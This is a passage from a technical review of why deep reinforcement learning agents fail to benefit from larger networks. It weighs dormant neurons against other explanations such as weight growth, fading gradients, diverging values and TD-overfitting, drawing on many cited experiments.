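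Where the residual connection goes also affects performance. SimBa normalises the input to each block but not the shortcut, whereas BRO normalises the signal before the shortcut branches off. In MR.Q, SimBa's arrangement performed better, especially in networks three times the normal size.

Finally, the researchers enlarged all three modules at once, to a total of 362 million parameters. MR.Q's usual design, which has no residual connections, failed completely. Adding residual connections prevented the collapse. Using dense training for the encoder, dynamic sparse training for the critic and static sparse training for the actor then improved performance substantially. The resulting agent had a high effective rank and very few dormant neurons. If its critic and actor had the study's usual 60% sparsity, about 237 million of the parameters were in use at any time.

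The same approach, without the separate encoder, also worked for SAC and DDPG with SimBa networks. Enlarging the ordinary networks made the agents worse, while the sparse versions improved with more width, depth or both. In a SAC agent with 207 million parameters, changing the connections during training helped the critic but hurt the actor.

These experiments provide the clearest evidence that architecture matters more than sparsity. They are weaker evidence on whether dormancy rises with network size, because they compare dormancy in the critic and actor only for the largest networks. They also increase width and depth together, so they can't show which one causes the trouble. They cover only two tasks, both of which involve simulated bodies learning to run.

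### Networks that grow during training

A network can also start small and grow as the agent learns. In *Neuroplastic Expansion in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues began with 20% to 25% of a full network and added connections at intervals, choosing those with the largest gradients. They used TD3, an actor-critic method similar to DDPG.

This growth rule cannot reactivate a dead ReLU neuron, because all the neuron's incoming and outgoing connections have zero gradient, so the rule never gives them priority. The method therefore also removes dead neurons and makes them available for later growth. To stop these changes from erasing useful skills, the agent revisits early experience more often once the number of active neurons stops changing quickly.

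On HalfCheetah, a task in which a two-legged robot learns to run, growing the network helped more when its final size was larger. Even adding connections at random improved the score. Agents with growing networks also kept a higher share of their neurons active than ordinary TD3 agents with the same final network size. However, this measure of activity, also used in the DrQ-v2 experiments, can count healthy neurons as inactive.

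A high share of active neurons did not guarantee a good score. Across five MuJoCo tasks, plasticity injection, which freezes the existing network and adds freshly initialised weights, kept the most neurons active but did well only on Hopper, one of the simpler tasks. Agents with gradually growing networks had fewer active neurons but outperformed the other methods on four of the five tasks. On image-based tasks, resets similarly produced the highest peaks in neuron activity but lower scores than gradual growth.

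*A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* adds whole blocks of neurons. Its critic starts with two residual blocks and gains a third after 50,000 updates and a fourth after 200,000. Each reset returns the critic to two blocks, and growth begins again. The agent also samples old experience less often. Larger networks kept improving its performance up to 23 million parameters, and on four tasks it outperformed versions with fixed-size critics.

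The steep drop in dormancy after each expansion could be mere dilution by new active neurons. If all blocks have the same number of neurons and every new neuron is active, dilution alone multiplies the dormant share by 2/3 when the network grows from two blocks to three, and by 3/4 when it grows from three to four. A share of 30% would therefore fall to 20% and then to 15% without any dormant neuron reactivating. Only larger drops would suggest that growth had reactivated old neurons. Tracking the original neurons separately would show whether it had.

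The paper's comparison with fixed networks is better evidence. Fixed critics with more parameters than the fully grown critic had a higher share of dormant neurons. Dilution cannot explain this, because the fixed networks had all their neurons from the start. The age of the new neurons is also unlikely to explain it. At the agent's replay ratio of 10, growth finishes 20,000 environment steps after a reset, and the later resets are 200,000 steps apart, so by the end of such an interval even the newest neurons have trained for 90% as long as the oldest.

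Growth may therefore reduce dormancy, but at each expansion the agent also restarts its optimiser and lowers the learning rate in proportion to the network's size. The rate has halved by the time the critic has four blocks. Smaller steps can reduce dormancy by themselves, as they did in the DQN experiments. Separating the two effects would require training a fixed four-block critic with the same optimiser restarts and learning-rate changes.

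## Changing the training target or the tasks

Better architectures help a large network cope with noisy, shifting value targets. Researchers have also changed what the network learns, so that training looks more like supervised learning. In MR.Q, the easiest module to enlarge was the encoder, which does not learn from bootstrapped value targets, so the choice of target may matter. If larger networks improve agents once the training signal is better, dormancy may be one symptom of a poor signal rather than the main obstacle. Testing that idea requires both dormant neuron counts and agents' scores, but few of the relevant experiments have both.

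### Predicting a value as a set of probabilities

A value network usually outputs one number per action and learns from the squared error. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, kept the bootstrapped target but turned the task into classification. They divide the range of possible values into $m$ bins with centres $z_1, \dots, z_m$. The network outputs a score for each bin, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities $\hat p_i$ that add up to 1. The value estimate is the average of the bin centres, weighted by these probabilities, and the loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers:

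$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\,\hat p_i(s,a), \qquad L = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \log \hat p_i(s,a)$$

The target probabilities $p_i$ come from the usual bootstrapped target $y$. In HL-Gauss, the version that worked best, each bin receives the portion of a normal distribution around $y$ that falls inside it:

$$p_i = \Phi\!\left(\frac{z_i + w/2 - y}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{z_i - w/2 - y}{\sigma}\right)$$

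Here $w$ is the width of a bin, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets how far the probability spreads. Farebrother and colleagues usually set $\sigma$ to $0.75w$. If the target is 10.9 and the bins are one unit wide, the network should learn these probabilities:

| Bin centre | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target probability | 3.0% | 26.6% | 49.1% | 19.5% | 1.6% |

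The remaining 0.1% lies further out, and the weighted average is 10.9. A simpler encoding, two-hot, puts 10% on bin 10 and 90% on bin 11, which gives the same average. (The paper's printed formula swaps the two weights.) On Atari, DQN did worse with two-hot targets than with squared error, so spreading the probability over neighbouring bins is important.

With squared error, the gradient on the output is twice the error, so an error of 29 produces ten times the gradient of an error of 2.9. With cross-entropy, the gradient on each bin's score is $\hat p_i - p_i$, which never exceeds 1 in size. But limiting the outputs and gradients is not enough, since a network with the same softmax output did no better than ordinary regression when trained with squared error.

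### Whether classification makes size useful

Farebrother and colleagues trained DQNs separately on 20 Atari games, using the Impala encoder and a mixture of one, two, four or eight experts. Replacing squared error with HL-Gauss, a classification loss, raised scores by about 30% regardless of the number of experts, and adding experts helped about equally under both losses. A single expert with HL-Gauss outperformed every agent that used squared error.

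The loss had a clearer effect on scaling when one network learned many games or versions of a game. In one test, residual networks of up to 44 million parameters each learned 63 variants of Asteroids. Beyond 18 layers, performance fell substantially with squared error but rose slightly with HL-Gauss. In another test, one network learned 40 games from recorded play. Agents trained with squared error stopped improving at 34 layers, while those trained with HL-Gauss kept improving up to 101 layers and 80 million parameters. That test had only one run per configuration.

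Further experiments connect the benefit of classification losses to changing targets. Farebrother and colleagues trained networks to predict a number from each CIFAR-10 photograph, then changed the targets four times, adding 8 to their average each time. The larger average should not make the task harder, yet the network trained with squared error fit each new set more slowly than the last. Networks trained with classification losses reached about the same error every time.

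Farebrother and colleagues also trained agents on recorded Atari play to evaluate the policy that had collected the data, rather than find a better one. The targets were still bootstrapped, but the policy behind them never changed, and most of HL-Gauss's advantage disappeared. Noise also mattered, because HL-Gauss beat squared error in Atari only when the games sometimes repeated the previous action at random. They did not measure dormancy, so their results cannot show whether classification kept more neurons active.

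Later tests found that the change does not suit every algorithm. Tarasov, Brilliantov and Kharlapenko (2024), in *Is Value Functions Estimation with Classification Plug-and-play for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, replaced squared error with HL-Gauss in three agents that learn from recorded data. ReBRAC penalises actions unlike those in the data, IQL avoids evaluating actions outside the data, and LB-SAC uses several critics. The table gives average normalised scores on two groups of tasks, before any retuning:

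| Agent | MuJoCo, squared error | MuJoCo, classification | AntMaze, squared error | AntMaze, classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 81.2 | 80.6 | 76.8 | 89.4 |
| IQL | 74.1 | 61.6 | 60.8 | 16.5 |
| LB-SAC | 74.9 | 57.8 | 3.0 | 6.8 |

Adjusting the bins recovered much of the performance IQL had lost on MuJoCo, but almost none of what it had lost on AntMaze, a set of maze tasks for a four-legged robot. When Tarasov and colleagues added layers to their plain fully connected networks, classification did not consistently improve scaling. They suggest that residual connections may be necessary, since Farebrother and colleagues saw the clearest scaling gains in networks that had them. Tarasov and colleagues do not report dormancy in their main results either.

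Nauman and colleagues enlarged critics that combine BRO's normalised residual network with a cross-entropy loss. With this network, cross-entropy gave better results than squared error, whether an agent learned one task or nine.

### Contrastive learning with very deep networks

A classification loss still trains the network on its own estimates. Contrastive reinforcement learning removes those estimates from the target. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, used it to train simulated robots to reach goals, such as a position in a maze, without rewards or demonstrations. Their critic has two encoders. One turns a state and an action into a list of numbers $\phi(s,a)$, and the other turns a goal into a list $\psi(g)$ of the same length. The critic scores the pair by how close the two lists are:

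$$f(s,a,g) = -\,\|\phi(s,a) - \psi(g)\|_2$$

(The paper omits the minus sign, without which training would push matching pairs apart.) For each example $i$, the agent takes a state and action from a past episode, together with a state $g_i$ that it reached later in the same episode. The critic must pick out $g_i$ from a set of $K$ goals, the rest of which come from other episodes:

$$L_i = -\log \frac{e^{f(s_i,a_i,g_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f(s_i,a_i,g_j)}}$$

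If the correct goal is at distance 1 and two incorrect ones are at distances 3 and 4, the critic gives the correct goal a probability of 0.84, and the loss is 0.17. The actor learns to choose actions that score highly for the goal it has to reach. Which goal is correct depends on what happened in the episode, not on the critic's estimates, although the data still change as the policy improves.

Wang and colleagues enlarged the actor and both encoders together, from the usual 4 layers to 64. The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spends near its goal. These are half of the ten tasks:

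| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, easy pushing task | 308 ± 33 | 762 ± 30 |
| Four-legged robot, big maze | 61 ± 20 | 441 ± 25 |
| Four-legged robot, hardest maze | 215 ± 8 | 387 ± 21 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 ± 1.3 | 649 ± 19 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 ± 1.2 | 159 ± 33 |

Greater depth improved performance on all ten tasks, often with a jump at a particular depth instead of a smooth rise. The humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal with 4 layers but walked upright with 16. In the U-shaped maze, performance kept improving up to 1,024 layers, although the actor had to stay at 512 because its loss exploded early in training at 1,024.

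Wang and colleagues compared depth and width on three tasks and found that adding width helped less. An agent with 8 layers of 256 neurons outperformed every 4-layer agent, including one with 2,048 neurons per layer. This reverses the usual pattern in value learning, where depth tends to cause more trouble than width.

The networks have a residual connection around every four layers. Each layer also has layer normalisation and the Swish activation function:

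$$\text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Removing layer normalisation made performance much worse, and replacing Swish with ReLU greatly reduced the benefit of depth. Unlike ReLU, Swish passes back some gradient for almost every negative input, so dead ReLU units could explain why depth helped less with ReLU. But Wang and colleagues did not measure dormancy with either function, and Swish's smoother shape could help in other ways.

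Comparing algorithms is a better way to judge the training target. On the same benchmark, SAC, which learned from a reward that was zero except near the goal, gained nothing from more than four layers. Depth also failed to help versions of SAC and TD3 that relabelled past attempts with goals the robot had reached, which makes rewards much more frequent. The contrastive loss therefore probably helps for some reason other than giving a large network more information than a sparse reward does, and the absence of bootstrapping is a plausible one.

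These deep contrastive agents made one update for every 40 environment steps, or at least 2.5 million updates over 100 million steps. The DQNs in the 2023 width test made about as many, so brief training alone does not explain why the contrastive agents avoided trouble. But the contrastive agents collected far more new experience between updates, which could have protected them.

Making training more like supervised learning did not always make depth useful. Wang and colleagues trained contrastive agents on a fixed dataset, so the data no longer changed with the policy. But increasing depth from 4 to 64 layers sharply reduced performance on two of three tasks and helped only slightly on the third.

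Part of the reason may be that deep agents gather better data. In another experiment, one agent explored while a deep and a shallow network both learned from its experience. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the explorer used a deep network, but both did poorly when the explorer used a shallow one. A deep network can therefore make better use of good data, but it cannot make up for poor data. An agent with a fixed dataset cannot collect more.

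### More tasks for one agent

Another way to change the training signal is to keep the usual loss and train one agent on more tasks. McLean and colleagues trained agents on sets of 10, 25 and 50 robot-arm tasks, where the set of 25 included the 10. The share of dormant neurons rose with network width on 10 tasks but not on 50. Across the three sets, large networks had a much smaller share of dormant neurons when they learned many tasks.

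Most of the benefit of width came from widening the critic. McLean and colleagues started with 1,024 neurons per layer in both the actor and the critic, then cut one of them to 400 or 200. With 10 tasks, shrinking the critic reduced performance substantially, while shrinking the actor made little difference. They suggest that the critic needs more capacity because it has to estimate values for every task.

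McLean and colleagues do not specify which dormancy threshold they used or whether their percentages refer to the actor, the critic or both, so it is unclear whether dormancy rose in the critics that benefited from extra width. If it did, the contrast with SimBa would be sharp, because the large critics of Ma and colleagues became more dormant and performed worse.

Training on more tasks does not always make larger plain networks perform better. McLean and colleagues found that plain networks improved with width, but Nauman and colleagues found that plain critics got worse with size, even when one agent learned nine humanoid tasks. The arm tasks McLean and colleagues used may be easier to learn together, since they share one robot and workspace and give frequent rewards. McLean and colleagues also found that four layers did no better than three, so their result is about width.

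When Nauman and colleagues used a normalised residual critic and a cross-entropy loss, the number of tasks did affect how much larger networks helped. Agents trained on one task stopped benefiting from larger networks at about 64 million parameters, while agents trained on several tasks were still benefiting beyond 250 million. The researchers also trained agents on 3, 6 or 9 tasks and compared them on the three tasks they had all learned. Training on more tasks improved performance on those three, especially for the largest networks.

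Nauman and colleagues found that gradients from different tasks conflicted less often in larger networks. This may be one reason multi-task agents benefit from larger networks, and it does not involve dormant neurons. They do not report dormancy in their main results.

The multi-task agents might keep more neurons active because they update less often, not because their tasks are more varied, since dormancy rose with the replay ratio in DQNs. They act in all their tasks in parallel and make two updates per parallel step, however many tasks there are, so an agent with 20 tasks makes 0.1 updates per environment step, compared with 2 for an agent with one task. Its batches are only four times larger. The same explanation could apply to McLean and colleagues' 50-task agents if they also made fewer updates per step. Comparing the number of dormant neurons in multi-task agents and in single-task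 agents trained at the same low replay ratio would separate the two explanations.

### Plasticity and size in language models

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, so its targets do not depend on its own estimates, but it can still lose plasticity. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained transformers of eight sizes on a repeating cycle of eight languages. Each task was 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of new text in one language. At the end of each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and used the area under the error curve to measure how quickly the copy's error fell. They then discarded the copy.

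Practice on other languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn in most of the models. Eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The table shows the number of tasks before this decline began, with sizes that leave out the parameters for representing the vocabulary:

| Parameters (millions) | 5 | 12 | 27 | 39 | 53 | 83 | 106 | 314 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks before the decline | 6 | 6 | 16 | 18 | 54 | 54 | 62 | 118 |

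The best-fitting curve was

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $P$ is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger would then last about 6.7 times as long, so size postpones the loss with diminishing returns. For a model with a billion parameters, the curve predicts a decline after about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens.

The evidence for diminishing returns is weaker than the evidence for delay. The exponent was estimated from eight models and has a standard error of 0.10, so it is still plausible that the exponent is 1, which would mean that the onset grows in proportion to size. The larger models also used lower learning rates, down to a third of the smallest model's, because those rates gave the best results on a short English test. The lower rates alone could delay the decline.

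Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained the three smallest models on a mixture of all eight languages instead of switching between them. These models eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly too, so networks can lose plasticity without sudden changes of task. Dormant neurons also accumulated, whereas dormancy fell in the small image classifiers trained on fixed labels.

The researchers measured dormancy with the relative score of Sokar and colleagues, at a threshold of 0.01. As the models cycled through the languages, the share of dormant neurons rose in the 53- and 106-million-parameter models. In the 12-million-parameter model, it did not rise after the fifth cycle, even though that model kept losing plasticity and lost the most of the three. A model can therefore keep losing plasticity without becoming more dormant, and a larger model can become more dormant but still keep its plasticity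 longer than a smaller one.

In each model, most of the dormant neurons were in one layer. More than 95% of neurons were dormant in the eighth of nine layers in the 53-million-parameter model, and nearly 80% in the tenth of eleven layers in the 106-million-parameter model. Because a neuron's score is relative to its layer's mean, a few very active neurons may have made the rest look dormant. If 95% of a layer's neurons score at most 0.01, the other 5% must average nearly 20 times the mean.

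The other signs of damage that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured were no more reliable. Average weight size rose in the 53-million-parameter model while it was still getting better at learning Vietnamese, and fell in the 106-million-parameter model for many cycles after that model had started getting worse.

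## Other explanations for the failure to scale

In the PQN experiments of Creus Castanyer and colleagues, the deep networks that collapsed had more dormant neurons than the shallow ones. They also had features of lower effective rank, weaker gradients and a flatter loss, and any of these could have stopped them learning. The failure to scale could therefore be due to something other than dormancy, such as redundant features, growing weights, fading gradients or faults in the way agents learn values. Any such cause should get worse as networks grow, and correcting it should make larger networks useful.

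### Active neurons that duplicate each other

Effective rank, the count of independent directions in a layer's features, can be low even when no neuron is dormant. The table gives the outputs of two layers, each with four neurons, on three states:

| State | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9, 12 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |

The dormancy scores in layer A are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, so none of its neurons is dormant at the usual thresholds. But each neuron outputs a fixed multiple of the first one's value, so the next layer effectively receives a single number, and layer A's effective rank is 1. Half of layer B's neurons are dead, yet its effective rank is 2.

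Dead neurons limit a layer's rank. Kumar and colleagues found effective ranks of 20 to 100 out of 512, which dead neurons alone could explain only if they made up 80% to 96% of each layer. If fewer were dead, many of the live neurons were redundant.

Their analysis suggests how bootstrapping could produce such redundancy. Imagine, for simplicity, that every state leads back to itself and gives a reward of 1. Each round of fitting captures only a fraction $a$ of the target along a given direction, and the next target builds on the result:

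$$q_{k+1} = a\,(1 + \gamma q_k), \qquad q_0 = 0$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a strong direction with $a = 0.9$ and a weak one with $a = 0.5$ have sizes 0.9 and 0.5 after one round of fitting. After many rounds, they settle at about 8.3 and 1.0, so the strong direction dominates. More neurons alone would not prevent this, because the damage comes from repeated fitting.

One experiment by Kumar and colleagues separates rank loss from dormancy that accumulates over training. They reinitialised the whole value network before each round of fitting in a small grid-shaped maze, and the rank still fell. A fresh network inherits no dead neurons, so the decline must have passed from one round to the next through the targets. As the rank fell, a linear layer on top of the features fitted the maze's true values less and less well. A penalty on the features' singular values improved agents that learned Atari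 games from recorded play.

The evidence for a link to network size is weaker. Rank fell with depth in PQN and was lower in the large SimBa critic, but neither comparison raised a large agent's rank while holding everything else constant.

### Weights that outgrow their updates

As described earlier, larger weights in a normalised network reduce the effect of each update. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* describes this using an effective learning rate. When updates have a roughly fixed size, as Adam's do, the effective learning rate is the learning rate $\eta$ set by the researcher, divided by the overall size of the weights. For plain gradient descent, it is $\eta$ divided by the square of that size. Researchers track the effective learning rate by measuring the size of the weights in each layer. Lee and colleagues combine the layers into one figure,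 in which the layers with the largest parameters count most.

In the 2024 paper, a small convolutional network was trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with random labels that were changed 500 times. With layer normalisation, the weights grew, the gradients shrank, and performance on later labels fell. Rescaling the weights to their original size after each change kept performance at the level of a new network. This is good evidence for a cause other than dormancy. Rescaling a normalised network does not change its output and should not change any neuron's activation, so it could not have revived a silent neuron directly.

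Wider layers may be more prone to this growth. A square layer of width $n$ has $n^2$ weights, each with a typical starting size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so their overall size is about $\sqrt{n}$. One Adam step can change each weight by about $\eta$, or the whole layer by $\eta n$. Relative to the layer's starting size, the step is

$$\frac{\eta n}{\sqrt{n}} = \eta\sqrt{n}$$

and quadrupling the width doubles it. The weights of a wider layer could therefore grow faster relative to where they began. But the wider layer also starts with larger relative steps, so growth may only bring it back to the pace of a narrower one.

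The evidence on frequent updates is more direct. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) reports that weights grow rapidly as the replay ratio rises in CrossQ, an actor-critic agent with batch normalisation. To counter this, it fixes the size of most of the weights, penalises growth in the final layer and slightly reduces the learning rate. *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (2025) reports that CrossQ with fixed-size weights performed better at each higher replay ratio.

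Weight growth can also be useful because it lowers the effective learning rate. In the 2024 paper, Rainbow often did worse with a constant effective learning rate than with freely growing weights. Adding an explicit schedule that lowered the rate from $6.25 \times 10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ made the agent outperform both standard Rainbow and Rainbow with layer normalisation across 57 Atari games. Some parts of the value function apparently require small steps. The slowdown is harmful when the task changes. In a sequence of ten games played twice, agents with fixed-size weights learned about as well on the second visit as new networks did, while ordinary Rainbow agents performed poorly on every game.

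These tests varied the replay ratio and the tasks but not the size of the network, so they are better evidence that weight growth causes lost plasticity than that it is the reason larger agents fail. SimbaV2, which also keeps the norm of its weights fixed, comes closer to testing scaling because it kept improving on hard humanoid tasks after SimBa had levelled off.

### Gradients that fade on the way back

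An early layer learns only from the gradient that reaches it through all the later ones. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the loss on layer $k$'s outputs, written as a row of numbers. In a network with $L$ layers, the gradient that arrives at layer $\ell$ is

$$g_\ell = g_L\, J_L\, J_{L-1} \cdots J_{\ell+1}$$

The matrix $J_k$ describes how layer $k$ responds to a small change in the layer before it. Computing the gradient in a deeper network involves multiplying more of these matrices together, so the gradient is more likely to shrink or explode. Width also matters because a sum over more inputs varies more unless the weights are smaller.

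Creus Castanyer and colleagues measured the norm, or overall size, of the gradients in their CIFAR-10 classifiers. The norm stayed stable at every network size when the labels were fixed, but when the labels changed during training, it shrank as the networks became deeper and wider. The deep PQN agents also had vanishing gradients.

The researchers tried two remedies. Multi-skip connections send the encoder's features directly to every later layer, which gives the gradient a short route back from any depth. The Kron optimiser adjusts each update using an estimate of the loss's curvature, including how weights affect one another, whereas Adam rescales each weight separately. Either remedy alone prevented the collapse of deep PQN networks. The table shows what happened when they applied the remedies more widely:

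| Agent and benchmark | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PQN, 57 Atari games | Both remedies | Better in 90% of games, median gain of 83% |
| PPO, Atari | Both, plus layer normalisation | Better in 84% of games, median gain of 31% |
| PPO, two simulated control tasks | Both, plus layer normalisation | Stable at every size, while the original collapsed as it grew |
| SAC and DDPG with SimBa | Kron only | Improved with size, while the original got worse |

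The SimBa result matters most for scaling, because changing only the optimiser made wider and deeper networks useful. No experiment has shown that reviving dormant neurons does the same in agents whose dormancy rises with network size. Kron needs more computation than Adam, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues could not test networks beyond a certain size.

It is less clear that weak gradients were the original problem. Dead ReLU neurons block gradients, so dormancy could have caused the weakness. If half the neurons in each of four layers died and the others kept independent random weights, the gradient reaching the bottom of the network would fall to about a quarter of its size. Growing weights could also be responsible, because PQN uses layer normalisation, which makes gradients smaller as weights grow. The main results for the improved agents include gradients and scores but not dormancy,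 so the remedies may also have kept neurons active.

Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026), in *SingularClip*, trace weak gradients to the weights' singular values, which measure how much a layer stretches or shrinks signals in different directions. In their experiments, these values grew more uneven during training. If a layer has singular values of 1 and 0.01, a gradient along the second direction passes back at a hundredth of its strength. This does little harm while the task stays the same, because training has built up the directions that the task uses. But a new task may need the neglected ones.

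To test this, Kastner and colleagues gave untrained networks a chosen number of strong directions and made all the others extremely weak, keeping the overall size of the weights constant. Networks with fewer strong directions took longer to fit a set of handwritten digits. Since these networks had not been trained before, neither accumulated dormancy nor weight growth can explain the delay. Their remedy is to periodically limit every singular value to between $1/c$ and $c$, with $c = 4$ in reinforcement learning. It is not known whether the unevenness gets worse in larger agents.

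### Values that grow without limit

A critic's errors can compound because its training targets include its own estimates. One way this happens is through overestimation, when the target uses the highest estimate among the available actions. If three actions are all worth 10 and the critic estimates them at 9, 10 and 12, the target uses 12, and the agent learns too high a value for the preceding state.

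Value estimates can also diverge, even when the target doesn't involve a maximum. Suppose a network with one weight $w > 0$ estimates the value of one state as $w$ and the next as $2w$, and no reward follows, so the true values are zero. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for the first state is $1.98w$. If training keeps updating only that state, each update increases $w$ and moves the target further from the estimate.

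Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared value growth with dormancy directly in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*. They ran SAC and TD3 on five MuJoCo tasks at replay ratios from 2 to 16, for a total of 612 runs. Most runs used wide networks (2,048 neurons in each hidden layer) without normalisation. They counted a run as diverged and stopped it if the critic's loss exceeded $10^8$ or its average value estimate exceeded $10^6$.

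On Walker2d and Ant at a replay ratio of 4, some runs diverged and others with identical settings did not. Bu and colleagues asked which measurements, taken after 15,000 steps, predicted divergence within 80,000. The scores below give the chance that a measure ranks a run that diverged above one that did not, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Measure | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of value estimates | 0.78 | 0.98 |
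| Fall in effective rank after learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Dormant share | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Dormancy was not a useful predictor. On HalfCheetah, more than three quarters of the critic's neurons went dormant, but no run diverged, and at a replay ratio of 16 returns kept rising through 60,000 steps. These results don't show that dormancy is harmless. Periodic resets raised the final return in all six paired runs, and a 2,048-neuron layer that loses three quarters of its neurons still has twice as many as a standard SAC layer. One run that continued to 200,000 steps ended below half its best return, and its values grew without formally diverging.

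Larger networks diverged more often. On Walker2d at a replay ratio of 16, all ten runs with wide networks diverged, compared with none of the 24 runs with 256 neurons per layer. The wide networks also used batches eight times as large, so width may not be the only reason.

Layer normalisation stopped the divergence on Walker2d at a replay ratio of 4. None of the 32 runs with it diverged, compared with 17 of 32 without it. The runs with layer normalisation also ended with almost no dormant neurons. But in the 15 pairs where neither run diverged, the median return was 85 with layer normalisation and 252 without. At least in these short runs, active neurons and bounded values were not enough for good performance.

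Noise can also make value learning fail. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added random errors to the observations or actions of SAC agents on three Control Suite tasks. They measured plasticity as the fraction by which the network could reduce its loss on a new prediction task in a fixed number of updates, so a drop from 0.5 to 0.1 gives a plasticity of 0.8.

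Noise sped up the loss of plasticity on harder tasks but could help preserve it on easier ones. The relative advantage of periodic resets grew with observation noise, as expected if lost plasticity were part of the problem. In the most difficult settings, though, unstable value estimates did more damage than any gradual loss of plasticity. The study does not compare network sizes, so it only addresses why agents fail in general.

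Large values can also harm the features without silencing any neurons. In 2024, Lyle and colleagues trained networks to predict random numbers with a constant added to all of them. The larger the constant, the worse the networks later learned new targets, even though the original targets never changed. One direction of the networks' features had come to represent the constant, and it was much larger than the others. If one singular value is 1,000 and nine others are 1, the first makes up 99.1% of the total, so the effective rank is 1 even though the features have ten independent directions. An agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step with $\gamma = 0.99$ has values near 100, so successful agents may have this problem as their values rise.

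### Overfitting to poor targets

A critic may also fit bad targets too closely. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, using BRO and SimbaV2 critics with widths from 256 to 4,096. They measured the temporal-difference error on the agent's training data and on held-out experience from the same source.

Larger batches, meaning more stored experiences per update, reduced the training error at every network size. But in critics 256 or 512 neurons wide, they often failed to reduce the held-out error or increased it. Wider critics could use much larger batches before this happened. Fu and colleagues call the effect TD-overfitting and suggest that small networks cannot keep the values of different states separate. Fitting one set of targets would then disturb the values of other states, and a larger batch would make the network fit the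 flawed targets more closely.

To test whether the targets were responsible, the researchers trained a second critic that only copied the main critic's targets and had no influence on the agent. Even a wide copy had a high error on held-out experience when the targets came from a narrow critic, but copies with 512 or 1,024 neurons did well when the targets came from a critic 2,048 neurons wide. The quality of the targets mattered more than the size of the network that learned them.

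From these results Fu and colleagues fitted a formula for the largest batch that avoids overfitting:

$$\tilde B(\sigma, N) \approx \frac{a}{\sigma^{\alpha}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + b\,N^{-\beta}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the replay ratio, $N$ is the model size, and the other letters are positive constants. The best batch size increases with model size, approaching an upper limit, and decreases as updates become more frequent. At a replay ratio of 8, it varied by a factor of about 40 across model sizes.

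An experiment that uses one batch size for every network could put some networks at a disadvantage. The penalty is usually moderate. Agents needed about 18% more data when the batch was two to four times too large. Poor batch sizes could hide a small benefit of width, but they are unlikely to explain a collapse.

These results count against that explanation for the failure to scale, because the small networks overfitted and the large ones produced better targets. But both architectures use normalised residual networks. When Bu and colleagues increased network size and batch size together without normalisation, their critics diverged. Larger networks may produce better targets only when something keeps the value estimates stable.

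### The case against dead units as a guide

*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* tested several of these explanations in the same way. Its 128 DQN agents received images from CIFAR-10 or a set of handwritten digits and chose one of ten actions for each image. In the simplest version, an action earned a reward if it matched the image's label. Every 5,000 steps, the researchers copied each agent's network and trained the copy on new random functions to see how well it could still learn.

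They then compared plasticity with the number of inactive units, the rank of the features, and the size and rank of the weights. Each measure correlated positively with plasticity in one setting and negatively in another. Most of the correlations were weak, and many networks lost plasticity without their units saturating. The researchers reasoned that a real cause should have a consistent effect, and concluded that none of these measures explains the loss of plasticity. They found the shape of the loss function a more promising explanation. When trained on new functions, networks that had trained longer still approached a low error, but more slowly and erratically.

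Norton, whose own experiments count live units, repeats the warning that dead units are an unreliable guide to plasticity. The changing signs of the correlations are less decisive about causes, because if several things can damage a network, one can vary while another causes the damage. Lyle and colleagues' 2024 study gives an example in which weight size can cause lost plasticity without rising and falling with it. Large weights can slow learning, but a network whose units have all saturated passes back no gradient, so its weights stop growing. It may then have smaller weights than a healthier network and still be unable to learn.

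The same study found that several mechanisms can act independently, including dead units, growing weights, large targets and units that have become almost linear. Treating one often did not prevent another from causing problems. In the image-classification tests, layer normalisation combined with a penalty on large weights worked most reliably. In Atari agents, layer normalisation helped modestly but the penalty interfered with learning, so a remedy from supervised learning may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

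In the 2023 tests, wider networks generally lost less plasticity, though even the largest that fitted on one graphics processor lost some. The tasks were simple, but the result counts against the idea that width itself causes the loss. The 2024 study also notes that resetting dead units cannot fix poor signal flow that a larger network has from initialisation, before any neuron has gone dormant.

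*Rethinking Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2026) proposes a different underlying cause. On this account, weights that suit an old task can be a poor local optimum for a new one, a point where small changes bring no improvement. Training then adjusts other weights to suppress the stuck neurons, which go dormant. Dormancy would result from the network's difficulty with related tasks, not from a general loss of its ability to learn.

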